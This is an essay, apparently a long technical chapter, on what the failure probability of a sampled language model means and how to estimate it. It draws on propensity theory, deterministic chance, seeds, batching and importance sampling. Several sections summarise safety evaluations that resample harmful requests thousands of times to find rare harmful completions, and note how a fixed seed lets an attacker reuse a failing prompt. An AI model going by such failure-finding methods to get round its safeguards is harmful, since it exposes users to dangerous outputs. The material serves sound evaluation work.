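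A propensity theorist can answer much of this for sampled models. The softmax formula is an explicit law that predicts the effects of untried changes. If a developer lowers the logit of "Sure" from 0 to −1, its probability at T = 1 should drop from 9.0% to 3.5%. Suppes's theorem is also easy to prove. The token probabilities are never negative and sum to one at every step, so if the software limits the length of answers, the probabilities of all possible answers also sum to one. The probability of any set of answers is the sum of its members' probabilities, which gives additivity. A researcher could carry out Hitchcock's investigation by reading the code.

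Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, argues that Popper's descriptions of propensities are circular, a problem that reading the code does not solve. We normally define a disposition by what it produces. Sugar, for example, is soluble because it dissolves when put in water. A die's 1/6 propensity to land on six might then be a disposition to produce sixes with a long-run frequency of 1/6. But a fair die could land on six every time. We can only say that the frequency will *probably* be close to 1/6, which uses probability to define probability. Rosenthal finds the same circularity in Popper's descriptions of propensities as generalized forces and as weighted possibilities.

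The same circularity arises with a language model. "Sure" occupies 9.0% of the line from 0 to 1, but the sampler picks it 9.0% of the time only if the draws are evenly spread, which is itself a claim about their probabilities. Rosenthal considers two ways out. One is to accept propensity as a basic concept that can't be defined in simpler terms, but then it is unclear why propensities obey the rules of probability or have anything to do with frequencies. The other, which Mellor and David Lewis took, is to define objective chance by its effect on rational belief. Lewis's Principal Principle requires someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better evidence about the outcome, to have exactly that degree of confidence that the event will happen. Rosenthal objects that this describes the effect of chances on our beliefs without explaining how they have it.

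Popper's theory is therefore a poor definition of probability. This matters less to an evaluator, who can use probability without defining it but still needs to know whether a number describes a log or a sampling set-up. In the faulty-update case, the failure rate across the million logged answers was 1.6%, and only the settings explain why three of those answers had a failure probability of 9.0%.

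### The propensity of a failure to have come from a prompt

Propensities, like causes, work in one direction. Bayes' theorem reverses conditional probabilities, turning the probability of a failure given a prompt into the probability of the prompt given a failure. Paul Humphreys showed in 1985 that these two facts conflict.

Suppose a test program sends a model one of two prompts, using a fresh seed each time. Prompt X asks for help clearing a disk, and prompt Y asks for a limerick. The program picks X 1% of the time and Y otherwise. The model fails on X once in 1,000 tries and on Y once in 100,000. Ten million runs should produce about 100 failures on X and 99 on Y. Given that a run failed, the probability that the program had picked X is 100/199, or about 50%.

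It is unclear what "the propensity of this failure to have come from X" could be, because the program picked the prompt first and the failure did not influence its choice. Humphreys describes three principles that people have used to assign a value in such cases, none of which agrees with Bayes' theorem.

| Basis for the number | Reasoning | "Propensity" of X given a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 100 of 199 failures are on X | 0.50 |
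| Conditional independence | A later failure can't change the program's earlier tendency to pick X | 0.01 |
| Zero influence | The failure has no causal influence on the choice of prompt | 0 |
| Fixity | By the time the failure occurs, the program has already picked X or it hasn't | 0 or 1 |

In Humphreys's original example, a photon may reach a half-silvered mirror and, if it does, may pass through it. Only photons that reach the mirror can pass through it, so Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1 that a transmitted photon reached the mirror. But by conditional independence, the propensity to reach the mirror given transmission keeps its original value, which is less than 1. Humphreys concludes that conditional single-case propensities are not probabilities.

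Miller and Christopher McCurdy reply that the propensity belongs to the set-up at the start, before either event. The test program and model together then have a propensity of 10 in a million to produce a failure on X and 19.9 in a million to produce any failure. The first divided by the second is about 50%, and nothing has to work backwards in time. Humphreys objects that this keeps the mathematics consistent by giving up the idea of a tendency that links the two events, leaving only a ratio of two tendencies of the original set-up. He is right, but this matters little to an evaluator, who wants the 50% to decide which prompt to investigate first and can use it that way without believing that a failure affects the earlier choice of prompt.

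Gillies answers with a long-run propensity. His example, from John Earman and Wesley Salmon, has two machines that make frisbees. One makes 800 a day, 1% of them defective, and the other makes 200 a day, 2% of them defective. If somebody picks one frisbee at random each day and records it only if it is defective, about two-thirds of the recorded frisbees will come from the first machine. An evaluator can do the same by running the test program about five million times and looking only at the hundred or so failures, about half of which should be on X. Humphreys thinks this brings back the reference classes that propensities were supposed to eliminate. Here, though, the reference class is hardly arbitrary, because it consists of the failed runs of one specified program.

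### Propensities as explanations of probabilities

Suárez thinks the mistake is to identify propensities with probabilities. He divides the view into two claims, that every objective probability is a propensity and that every propensity is a probability, and rejects both.

Suárez uses an example of Salmon's against the first claim. A person shot in the head may have a 3/4 propensity to die, but a dead person has no propensity to have been shot, although the probability of a shooting given a death makes sense. Suárez adds an example that doesn't depend on the order of events. He flies to North America with a probability of 0.9 in spring, and he calculates from his overall rate of travel that the probability of its being spring, given that he flies, is 0.56. His travelling doesn't bring on spring, though spring makes him more likely to travel. He uses Humphreys's photon against the second claim,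 because its propensities produce a contradiction when we write them as conditional probabilities.

A follower of Gillies could try to save part of the identification by counting as propensities only those probabilities that depend solely on the repeatable conditions. The probability of failure given the set-up would then be a propensity, and the probability of a prompt given a failure would not. Suárez considers this reply and finds the boundary arbitrary. His example is his own propensity to fly in spring, which he clearly has even though he flies in other seasons too and spring isn't a condition that every flight requires. The boundary is clearer for software, because the test program passes the prompt to the model as an input but never uses the failure as an input when it picks the prompt.

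Suárez proposes instead that propensities explain probabilities. A set-up has a propensity, which shows itself in a probability distribution over outcomes, and experimenters test that distribution by counting outcomes. *Philosophy of Probability & Statistical Modelling* defends the same three-way distinction between propensities, probabilities and frequencies. The distinction fits sampled models well. The weights, prompt and sampling rule produce a distribution over answers, and the log records how many answers failed. The 50% for prompt X is then an ordinary probability with no propensity of its own, so the paradox disappears.

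The drawback is that "propensity" no longer explains what a probability is. Suárez accepts this, and he also accepts that nobody can test propensities directly. It is less clear what the extra concept adds for a language model. Suárez treats the relation between a propensity and its probabilities as irreducible, but in a sampled model one can trace most of that relation through the code. An evaluator can call the set-up the generating conditions, call p(x) a probability, and lose very little by leaving out propensities.

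### When the average is a propensity

This reading applies most directly to a fixed prompt. The model's weights and settings don't determine which prompts it receives, so the failure rate averaged over prompts is a propensity only if the set-up includes the way prompts are selected.

A test program that draws each prompt from a fixed distribution meets this condition. The program and the model form a set-up that anyone with both can run again, and its propensity to produce a failure is one in a million per run with Model A, B or C. On a single-case theory in which propensities change as events unfold, the propensity becomes p(x) once the program has drawn a prompt x. With Model A, p(x) is still one in a million for every prompt, but this isn't true of Model B or C.

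In public traffic, people choose the prompts instead of a program, and the mix depends on who has signed up, what they use the chatbot for and whether schools have exams that week. When a company says that its model fails once per million uses, it is describing the model together with its customers. If the company then sells the model to hospitals, the old figure no longer applies, even if the weights and temperature are unchanged.

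Popper's die example also applies to prompts. Suppose a security firm sends twenty carefully designed attacks on a day with a million ordinary prompts. The attacks are part of that day's traffic and barely affect its failure rate. But nobody should give them a failure probability of one in a million, because a different process produced them.

A long-run theorist can still treat traffic as repeatable if it is stable enough. Gillies's theory covers cases such as the proportion of 40-year-old men who survive to 41. Suárez explains that the theory restricts which cases count as repetitions, because survival rates differ between periods and cultures. A company could likewise claim a propensity for its office customers in the autumn of 2026, and could partly check this claim by watching the daily failure counts. With a million independently chosen prompts a day and a failure rate of one in a million,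 eight or more failures should occur on about one day in 98,000, or once in roughly 270 years. If such a day comes in the first month, the original rate was probably wrong or the set-up has changed. With Model B, one customer who kept resending a bad prompt would be enough to produce that many failures in a day.

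## Whether a model that is deterministic given its seed has failure chances

A sampled model's answer is a function of the prompt and the seed. When Ana presses Enter and the server picks a seed, that seed either leads to a command that deletes her files or it doesn't. Anyone with a copy of the model could run it on the same prompt and seed to find out which before she reads the answer. Her answer therefore seems to have a failure probability of 0 or 1. On this view, "once per million uses" describes only our ignorance of which seeds are bad, like a gambler's odds on a card that is already face down on the table.

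Engineers have argued about a very similar objection for decades, because ordinary software is deterministic too and usually has no sampler at all.

### The same dispute over ordinary software

If a bug makes a program fail on a certain input, the program will fail on that input every time. Reliability engineers call such failures systematic and contrast them with the random failures of parts that wear out. Singpurwalla (1995) argued in *The failure rate of software* that talking about a piece of software's failure rate generally makes no mathematical sense, and that where it does, the rate is personal and exists only in the engineer's mind.

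Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ladkin defended failure probabilities on the grounds that inputs arrive unpredictably. Littlewood (2000) writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the word "systematic" correctly describes how a fault causes a failure but is misleading about when failures happen. Nobody can predict the program's next failure because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. Deterministic faults can also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In a large collection of problem reports from IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use.

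Regulators had practical reasons to settle the question. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. That requirement is meaningless if software has no failure probability. In 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned an expert meeting to find a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in its risk models. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2011) reports that the experts established one and agreed that such models can include software failure probabilities.

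Daniels and Tudor (2022) disagree. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they write that a mechanical engineer who wants a reliability figure for software should expect either "1" or "0". Their better argument is that the probability of failure may change from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter at every run. It succeeds 65,535 times in a row, then gives a wrong answer on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

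These examples show that a program's good record may not predict its future reliability, but they don't show that software has no failure probability. They are also less typical of language models than of ordinary programs, because a model's weights don't change while it answers prompts. The leap-year bug could still occur in a chatbot whose hidden instructions include the date, and a test in March would miss it because no prompts would be dated 29 February.

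Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish uncertainty in the world, such as how a coin will land, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether the coin is fair. They treat whether a program will fail on a randomly selected demand as uncertainty in the world, and interpret the probability of failure as a limiting frequency. We can learn this frequency through more testing, but not which demand will come next.

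This reply works well for a failure rate averaged over prompts. It makes sense of Model B, which always fails on one prompt in a million, because nobody knows when a customer will send a bad prompt. It works less well for p(x), the failure probability of a single prompt, because we already know the prompt and only the seed is unknown.

### An urn of prompts and seeds

Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* shows how a deterministic program can produce the same statistics as a game of chance. In the model, each run of the program adds a ball to an urn. The ball is labeled with the run's number and input, and it is white if the run succeeded and black if it failed.

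After a long time, the urn holds the program's whole history. Somebody now stirs it, draws a ball, notes the colour, puts the ball back and repeats. Every ball is equally likely to come up each time, so the draws are independent and the probability of black is the share of black balls. The inputs also come up in the same proportions as in real use. The program can be deterministic because all the uncertainty comes from the draw. Determinism only guarantees that balls with the same input have the same colour.

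To extend this to a sampled model, we write both the prompt and the seed in red. Two balls with the same prompt can then differ in colour, unless they also share a seed. For p(x), we fill an urn with one ball for each possible seed, all labelled with the prompt x. For the average failure rate, we combine the urns for different prompts in proportion to how often users send each prompt. Model A's black balls are scattered over all prompts, while Model B's are all on a few prompts, whatever the seed.

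Ladkin's other way to include randomness is to split the program at each random step and treat every possible result as the start of a separate program. He warns that the number of cases explodes if there are many such steps. A language model takes a random step at every token, so this method would be impractical for an answer of even twenty tokens. Labelling the ball with the seed avoids the problem.

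Ladkin's argument requires the program to start from the same state on every run. A server that doesn't reset its random number generator between answers doesn't meet this requirement, but we can fix the model by writing the generator's current state, instead of the seed, on the ball.

A more serious limitation is that stirring the urn makes its draws independent, whereas the prompts in the original history may not have been. The urn therefore gives the right failure rate for that history but loses any clusters of failures, such as those from a customer who keeps resending one of Model B's bad prompts.

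### How many seeds fail?

Some software accepts only 32-bit seeds, of which there are 4,294,967,296. If p(x) is one in a million and all seeds are equally likely, about 4,295 of them lead to a failure on x. Someone with enough computing power could list all of these seeds. Even then, a server that kept picking seeds evenly would fail on x about once in a million tries, so the rate can't be just a measure of ignorance about which seeds are bad.

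At much lower probabilities, there are too few seeds for the failure rate to match the token probabilities. Suppose the model's token probabilities give failing answers to x a total probability of one in a trillion. With 4.3 billion seeds, the expected number of failing seeds is 0.004. There is a 99.6% chance that no seed fails, in which case the model will never fail on x, however often somebody tries. If one seed fails, the true failure rate is one in 4.3 billion, about 233 times the one-in-a-trillion probability.

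| Failure probability calculated from the tokens | Expected failing seeds, 32-bit | Expected failing seeds, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4,295 | 18 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.3 | 18 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.004 | 18 million |

The calculation treats the generator as if it scattered failing answers over the seeds at random, which is reasonable for a good generator. We can define p(x) as either the total probability of the failing answers or the fraction of seeds that fail. For common failures, the choice makes no practical difference. But if the failing answers have a total probability of one in a trillion and the server uses 32-bit seeds, the fraction of failing seeds is almost certainly zero. Averaged over many such prompts, the two definitions should still agree. Of a million such prompts, about 4,300 would have a failing seed, which brings the average fraction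 back to one in a trillion.

### One seed for everybody

Suppose a company runs Model A, which fails once in a million tries on every prompt, but an engineer sets the seed to 42 for all requests. Each prompt now has only one possible answer. For about one prompt in a million, 42 is a failing seed, so Model A always fails on those prompts and never fails on the rest. It now behaves like Model B, although its weights and temperature are unchanged.

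The average failure rate stays close to one in a million if users send enough different prompts. With fewer prompts, luck matters more:

| Number of equally common prompts | Expected number that always fail | Likely average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Zero (99.9% likely), otherwise 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | Zero (37% likely), 1 per million (37%) or higher (26%) |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 per million (95% likely) |

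These figures assume that different prompts have unrelated failing seeds. This could be wrong, because a fixed seed gives every prompt the same draws. In an extreme case, every prompt would fail exactly when the first draw exceeded 0.999999, and a single seed would make either all prompts fail or none. Software that orders the tokens from most to least likely before each draw comes a little closer to this case, because high draws then select unlikely tokens for every prompt.

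Like a fixed seed, temperature zero makes each prompt either always fail or never fail. But it can greatly change the average failure rate across prompts, because the model then always takes the most likely token. With a fixed seed, the model can still pick unlikely tokens, but it picks the same ones each time a prompt is run.

If the server draws a fresh seed for each request, a customer who gets a bad answer can resend the prompt and will almost certainly get a good one. If the seed is fixed, resending the prompt returns the same bad answer, though adding a word to it probably helps. A fixed seed also lets an attacker who finds one failing prompt use it as often as he likes. So a propensity theorist who attributes a failure probability to the whole sampling set-up has to include how the server chooses seeds.

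A log of outcomes may not show how they were produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes chance, which concerns the process that produced a sequence, from randomness, which concerns the sequence's lack of pattern. If a program takes its seed from the computer's clock, and it was a matter of chance when somebody started the program, the resulting sequence came about by chance. If a programmer types in the same seed by hand, the sequence is exactly the same. The sequence isn't random in the strict sense in either case, because a short program and the seed are enough to reproduce it.

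### Philosophers against chance in a deterministic world

Popper wrote in 1982 that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism", and David Lewis agreed that reconciling the two "can't be done". In *Deterministic Chance* (2010), Glynn quotes both and complains that people have often assumed this incompatibility without argument.

Schaffer (2007) argues in *Deterministic Chance?* that the only chances in a deterministic world are zero and one. He thinks that anything worth calling a chance must be connected in the right way to several other things, including rational belief, possibility and the laws of nature, and that only zeros and ones have all these connections in a deterministic world. His three main arguments are easy to apply to Ana's answer once the server has picked a seed.

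The argument from belief uses Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires our confidence in an event to match its known chance, whatever else we know about the past and the laws of nature. Someone who knew the weights, the prompt and the seed could work out the model's answer, and should then be certain whether the model fails. If the chance of failure has to match this person's confidence, that chance must be 0 or 1.

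Schaffer also holds that an event with a chance above zero must be possible, meaning that it happens in some world with the same laws and the same history up to now. If Ana's seed leads to a good answer, there is no such world in which she gets a bad one. Finally, chances should follow from the laws of nature together with history, and deterministic laws never give a particular event a chance of one in a million.

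There could still be a chance of failure before the server picks the seed. Some computers take seeds from electronic noise. If that noise is truly indeterministic, even Lewis could say that the answer had a one-in-a-million chance of failing until the computer read the noise. He allowed chances to change over time. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, someone tosses a coin at each fork in a labyrinth, and their chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at 11:00, 26% at 11:30 and 78% at 11:45. Ana's chance of a failure would similarly jump from one in a million to 0 or 1 when the computer read the noise. But many servers take their seeds from another deterministic generator, so the same objection applies to the choice of seed.

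### Chances at a higher level

Glynn replies that the laws of physics aren't the only laws. Mendel's laws of heredity give a probability of 3/16 that a cross between two pea plants of a certain kind will produce a plant with round, green peas. Biologists test these laws and use them to explain and predict results, and the laws would work equally well if physics were deterministic. Physics would then give the same outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Glynn sees no contradiction, because a chance depends on the level of description as well as on the event and the time, so the outcome can have a chance of 3/16 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of particles.

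This also gives Glynn an answer to the argument from belief. A person who knows where every particle is has information about the outcome that the genetic chance doesn't capture. We should exclude that information when we apply the Principal Principle to the genetic chance. In the same way, someone who has looked up Ana's seed and rerun the model should ignore the one-in-a-million figure, but this doesn't make it the wrong number for everyone else.

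List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, worry that a critic could still dismiss higher-level chances as ignorance under another name. They try to prevent this with a mathematical model that starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeats one step. Each step doubles the number and, if the result is more than 1, subtracts it from 2. Starting from 1/7, this gives 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on, with no randomness.

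We can then record only an A for each number up to one half and a B for each larger one. The sequence from 1/7 begins A, A, B, B, A, B. Every possible sequence of As and Bs comes from some starting number. The starting numbers that give any particular ten-letter sequence together occupy 1/1,024 of the line, which is the probability of any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses. Someone who describes the system only in letters can know every letter so far and still find both A and B possible next. List and Pivato therefore think there is real chance at the level of letters.

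They also offer a test for whether a probability reflects only ignorance. It does if complete information about the past, at the chosen level of description, would turn it into 0 or 1. Suppose a gambler has thrown two dice behind a screen. You may still give a double one a probability of 1/36, but the dice have already landed, and removing the screen would reveal the result. Before the throw, complete information about earlier throws wouldn't turn that probability into 0 or 1.

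A sampled model passes this test if we describe it by its prompts, settings and answers, and each answer gets a fresh seed. Two uses with the same prompt and history at this level of description can then differ in whether they fail. If the description includes seeds, the model does not pass the test.

The starting number in List and Pivato's example resembles a seed, except that it can have infinitely many digits. A computer's seed is finite, so the text of an answer gradually narrows down which seed could have produced it. If each new token rules out half of the remaining seeds, only about one 32-bit seed is left after 32 tokens, and someone with the weights could find it by trying all 4.3 billion. From then on, the text so far determines the rest of the answer. By List and Pivato's test, there is chance at the level of tokens for the first few dozen tokens and none after that, unless the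 software introduces new randomness.

This way of creating chances may also seem too easy. Nobody can measure every particle in a pea plant, but an engineer can often look up a seed in a log. If the engineer deletes the seeds from the log, does the model acquire chances? List and Pivato would say that it always had them relative to descriptions that omit the seed, whatever our reasons for choosing such a description. This is consistent, but it means that whether the model really has failure chances has no answer until somebody chooses a level of description.

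Others keep objective probabilities but give up the word "chance". Lyon argues in *Deterministic probability* that the probabilities in deterministic theories are a third kind, neither chances nor degrees of belief. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, reserves the word for quantum mechanics and distinguishes general probabilities from single-case ones. A general probability is the probability that a randomly picked member of a class has some property. On this account, p(x) is the general probability that a seed fails on x, and it doesn't change when the server picks a seed. The single-case probability for that seed is 0 or 1. The determinism objection is therefore correct about Ana's answer but doesn't undermine p(x).

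### Why the exact spread of seeds hardly matters

Some process has to pick the random seed, and real servers may not pick all seeds equally often. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that such unevenness often makes little difference. In *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow explains this idea, called the method of arbitrary functions, with a roulette wheel that has alternating black and red pockets. The speed of the spin determines the colour. A slightly faster spin changes black to red, and a little more speed changes it back, so the speeds that lead to black form many narrow bands, separated by equally narrow red ones. About half of the spins will therefore fall in black bands, whether the croupier usually spins fast or slowly.

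Almost any smooth spread of speeds gives this result, but not every spread does, since a croupier with perfect control could use only speeds from the black bands. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up as it started. An engineer who fixes a language model's seed likewise makes the model give the same output each time it runs on the same prompt.

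Suppose a server uses the time in milliseconds as its seed, and its generator scrambles neighbouring seeds thoroughly. On the locked-house prompt, the model explained how to pick a lock about 2.0% of the time, so failing seeds would be about 50 milliseconds apart on average. Nobody can time a keystroke well enough to avoid them, so about 2% of answers will fail whatever time of day most customers write.

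For rarer failures, the seeds have to be spread over a longer period. If p(x) is one in a million, failing milliseconds are on average about 17 minutes apart. A day contains about 86 of them, and requests spread over many days will fail about once in a million tries, even if evenings are busier than mornings. But if an office sends the prompt only between 9:00 and 9:10 on one morning, there is a 55% chance that no millisecond in that window is a failing one. The philosopher Michael Strevens states the general condition precisely. The share of starting conditions that lead to the outcome must be about the same in every small region, and the starting conditions must be spread roughly evenly within each region. For a failure rate of one in a million, a "small" region has to be many millions of seeds wide.

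Gallow describes a case in which the choice of seed does matter. A slot machine uses a seeded generator and pays out on about one pull in 1,000. Its owners picked six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to choose one. Only the third seed leads to a payout on the 300th pull. Someone who knows all this should give that payout a probability of 1/6, not 1/1,000. Among 6,000 casinos with such a machine, about 1,000 should see a payout on the 300th pull. Likewise, if a tester rolls a die to choose among six saved seeds, one of which produces a failure on x, the next answer has a failure probability of 1/6 even if p(x) is one in a million.

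The method still has to assume a distribution of starting conditions. If this distribution is itself a matter of chance, the explanation of chance is circular in the same way that Rosenthal found Popper's propensities to be. Some philosophers instead use the proportion of starting conditions, and others use their actual frequencies. Gallow uses the degrees of belief that a reasonable person would have before seeing any evidence. This makes chance only partly a matter of ignorance, because how starting conditions lead to outcomes is a fact about the world. As Gallow points out, a casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew it was loaded. Similarly, a company couldn't defend a faulty update that doubled the number of failing seeds by saying that nobody knew which seeds they were.

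Proportions are better defined for seeds than for most physical systems. The speed of a wheel is continuous, and one can change the proportion of speeds that lead to black by measuring speed on a strange enough scale. Seeds form a finite list, so everyone who counts the failing ones gets the same number. Engineers can check separately whether a server picks from the list evenly.

### When identical requests get different answers

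On a busy server, the prompt and the seed often don't determine the answer. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

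The researchers found that outputs differ mainly because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up numbers. The order matters because computers keep only a limited number of digits. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In practice, the differences between batches are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. The researchers rejected the popular explanation that chips do many calculations in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

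The researchers rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that do this arithmetic on the chip, so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with the better version of the new kernels, compared with 26 seconds before.

This is weak evidence for the kind of chance Lewis and Schaffer had in mind, because the server always produces the same answers when it receives exactly the same requests from all users. In the urn, each ball needs a third label, for the batch, and the three labels together again fix its colour. Littlewood had described the same thing in ordinary software, where some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the computer are doing.

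Batches do make it more reasonable to describe a served model without its lowest-level details. An engineer can choose and record a seed, but customers can't see or control what other customers are sending at the same moment. For them, even a model at temperature zero can have a p(x) between 0 and 1. If a test required the name of the borough at that point in the answer, eight of the 1,000 answers about Feynman (0.8%) would have failed.

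That figure is less dependable than a share of seeds, however. A server can be programmed to pick seeds evenly, but the mix of batch sizes depends on how many people are using the service. The same test at four in the morning could easily give a different percentage, even with the same weights, prompt and temperature.

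## Measuring the failure probability of a single prompt

To measure p(x), an evaluator keeps the weights, prompt, temperature and sampling rule fixed and lets only the random draws vary. This probability is the total probability of the failing answers, and each answer's probability is the product of token probabilities that the model computes. In principle, an evaluator could therefore calculate p(x) without running any tests, but there are far too many answers to add up.

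If every token in an ordinary ten-token answer has a probability of 0.3, the whole answer has a probability of 0.3^10, or about six in a million. With a hundred such tokens, the probability is about 5 × 10^-53. Almost any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, so a failure probability of one in a million is usually the sum of the much smaller probabilities of a vast number of failing answers.

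In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate that GPT-2 Small, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10^30 years. They also consider computing the chance that each partial answer will end in a failure. But before the model has written anything, that chance is p(x), so computing it requires a sum over all the same sequences. Evaluators therefore have to estimate p(x) from a sample of answers.

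### Running the same prompt many times

The simplest way to estimate p(x) is to run the prompt N times with fresh seeds and divide the number of failures by N. With N = 1, the result can only be 0 or 1, whatever p(x) is. If a benchmark collects one answer per prompt and reports a failure rate of 5%, that figure is an average over its prompts, and the benchmark will usually record a 0 for a prompt whose p(x) is 30%.

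For small p(x), the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(N·p(x)). Reducing it to 10% requires enough samples to produce about 100 failures.

| p(x) | Tries per expected failure | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Tries for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

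In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, each try used about 1,800 tokens, half of them for the model that judged the answer. At that rate, 100 million tries of a single prompt would use 180 billion tokens, which would cost $90,000 at 50 cents per million tokens.

Evaluators can run each prompt thousands of times, though, which is enough to learn a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training. They collected one answer to each request at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1.

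| Model | Prompts that failed in one try at temperature 0 | Prompts that failed at least once in 10,000 tries at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries affected which model looked safer. The larger Llama model failed on fewer prompts than Qwen at first, but it failed on more once each prompt had over 1,000 tries.

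The columns are hard to compare because they describe sampling set-ups with different temperatures. The right-hand column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, again a language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of perfectly safe prompts appear to fail at least once. The Olmo result suggests this judge was more accurate than that. Even if all of Olmo's failures were false alarms, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. If it was as accurate on the other models, false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama.

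A few tries usually reveal only the prompts that fail often. Larsen estimated that classifying prompts by a single answer puts 7.6% of them in the wrong category, and recommended at least three answers per prompt. Three are enough to show what a model usually does, but a prompt with a p(x) of 1% has a 97% chance of passing all three. The chance of passing N independent tries is (1 − p(x))^N, so the same prompt would pass five tries 95% of the time and 150 tries 22% of the time.

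Broadwater and Broadwater looked at the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five good answers out of five. Of these, 790 failed at least once in a separate run of 150 answers per prompt. A program trained on the wording of prompts and the results of the first five tries could partly predict which ones would fail. Among the tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% overall. An evaluator who can't run every prompt thousands of times could use such a ranking to choose which ones to run that often.

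### The effect of temperature

*Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B at several temperatures. Each model answered about 90 prompts 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The average failure rate hardly changed for three of the models, but GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the drop doesn't show that a higher temperature made the model refuse harmful requests more reliably.

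The study concludes that estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. This may be true of an average over 90 prompts that fail a few percent of the time, but not of p(x) for one prompt. If p(x) is 5%, an estimate from 50 answers has a typical error of about 3 percentage points. If p(x) is one in a million, 50 answers will almost never include a failure.

Repeated answers are also less informative if they aren't independent. If a service stored its first answer and returned it 100 times, those answers would count as only one observation. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* checks for this and reports 100 unique samples for every prompt at every temperature. "Unique" may only mean that there were 100 separate records. If it means 100 different texts, the result would be surprising at temperature 0, since a large Qwen model produced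 only 80 different texts in 1,000 tries at that temperature in the Thinking Machines experiment.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes much less computation than direct sampling to estimate a small p(x). The evaluator builds an altered version of the model that fails often, samples answers from it, and corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

Suppose the original model has only two possible outcomes for a prompt, a failure with probability one in a million and a good answer otherwise. In the altered version, each outcome has probability one half.

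| Outcome | Probability in the original model | Probability in the altered model | Weight (original ÷ altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| Good answer | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 1.999998 |

1. The evaluator draws 1,000 answers from the altered model. Say 490 of them are failures.
2. Each failure counts as 0.000002 of a failure, because the altered model produces it 500,000 times as often as the original does. Good answers count as zero.
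3. The total is 490 × 0.000002 = 0.00098. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives an estimate of 0.98 in a million.

The typical error is about 3%. To match that by running the original model, the evaluator would need about a billion answers.

This example is circular, because we had to know the failure probability to calculate the weight. With a real model, we don't know the total probability of all failing answers, but we can calculate the probability of any particular answer once we have it, by multiplying its token probabilities. The evaluator does this for each sampled answer $y_i$, using the original model's probabilities P and the altered model's probabilities Q:

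$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,f(y_i)$$

Here f is 1 for a failing answer and 0 for a good one. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every failing answer that the original can.

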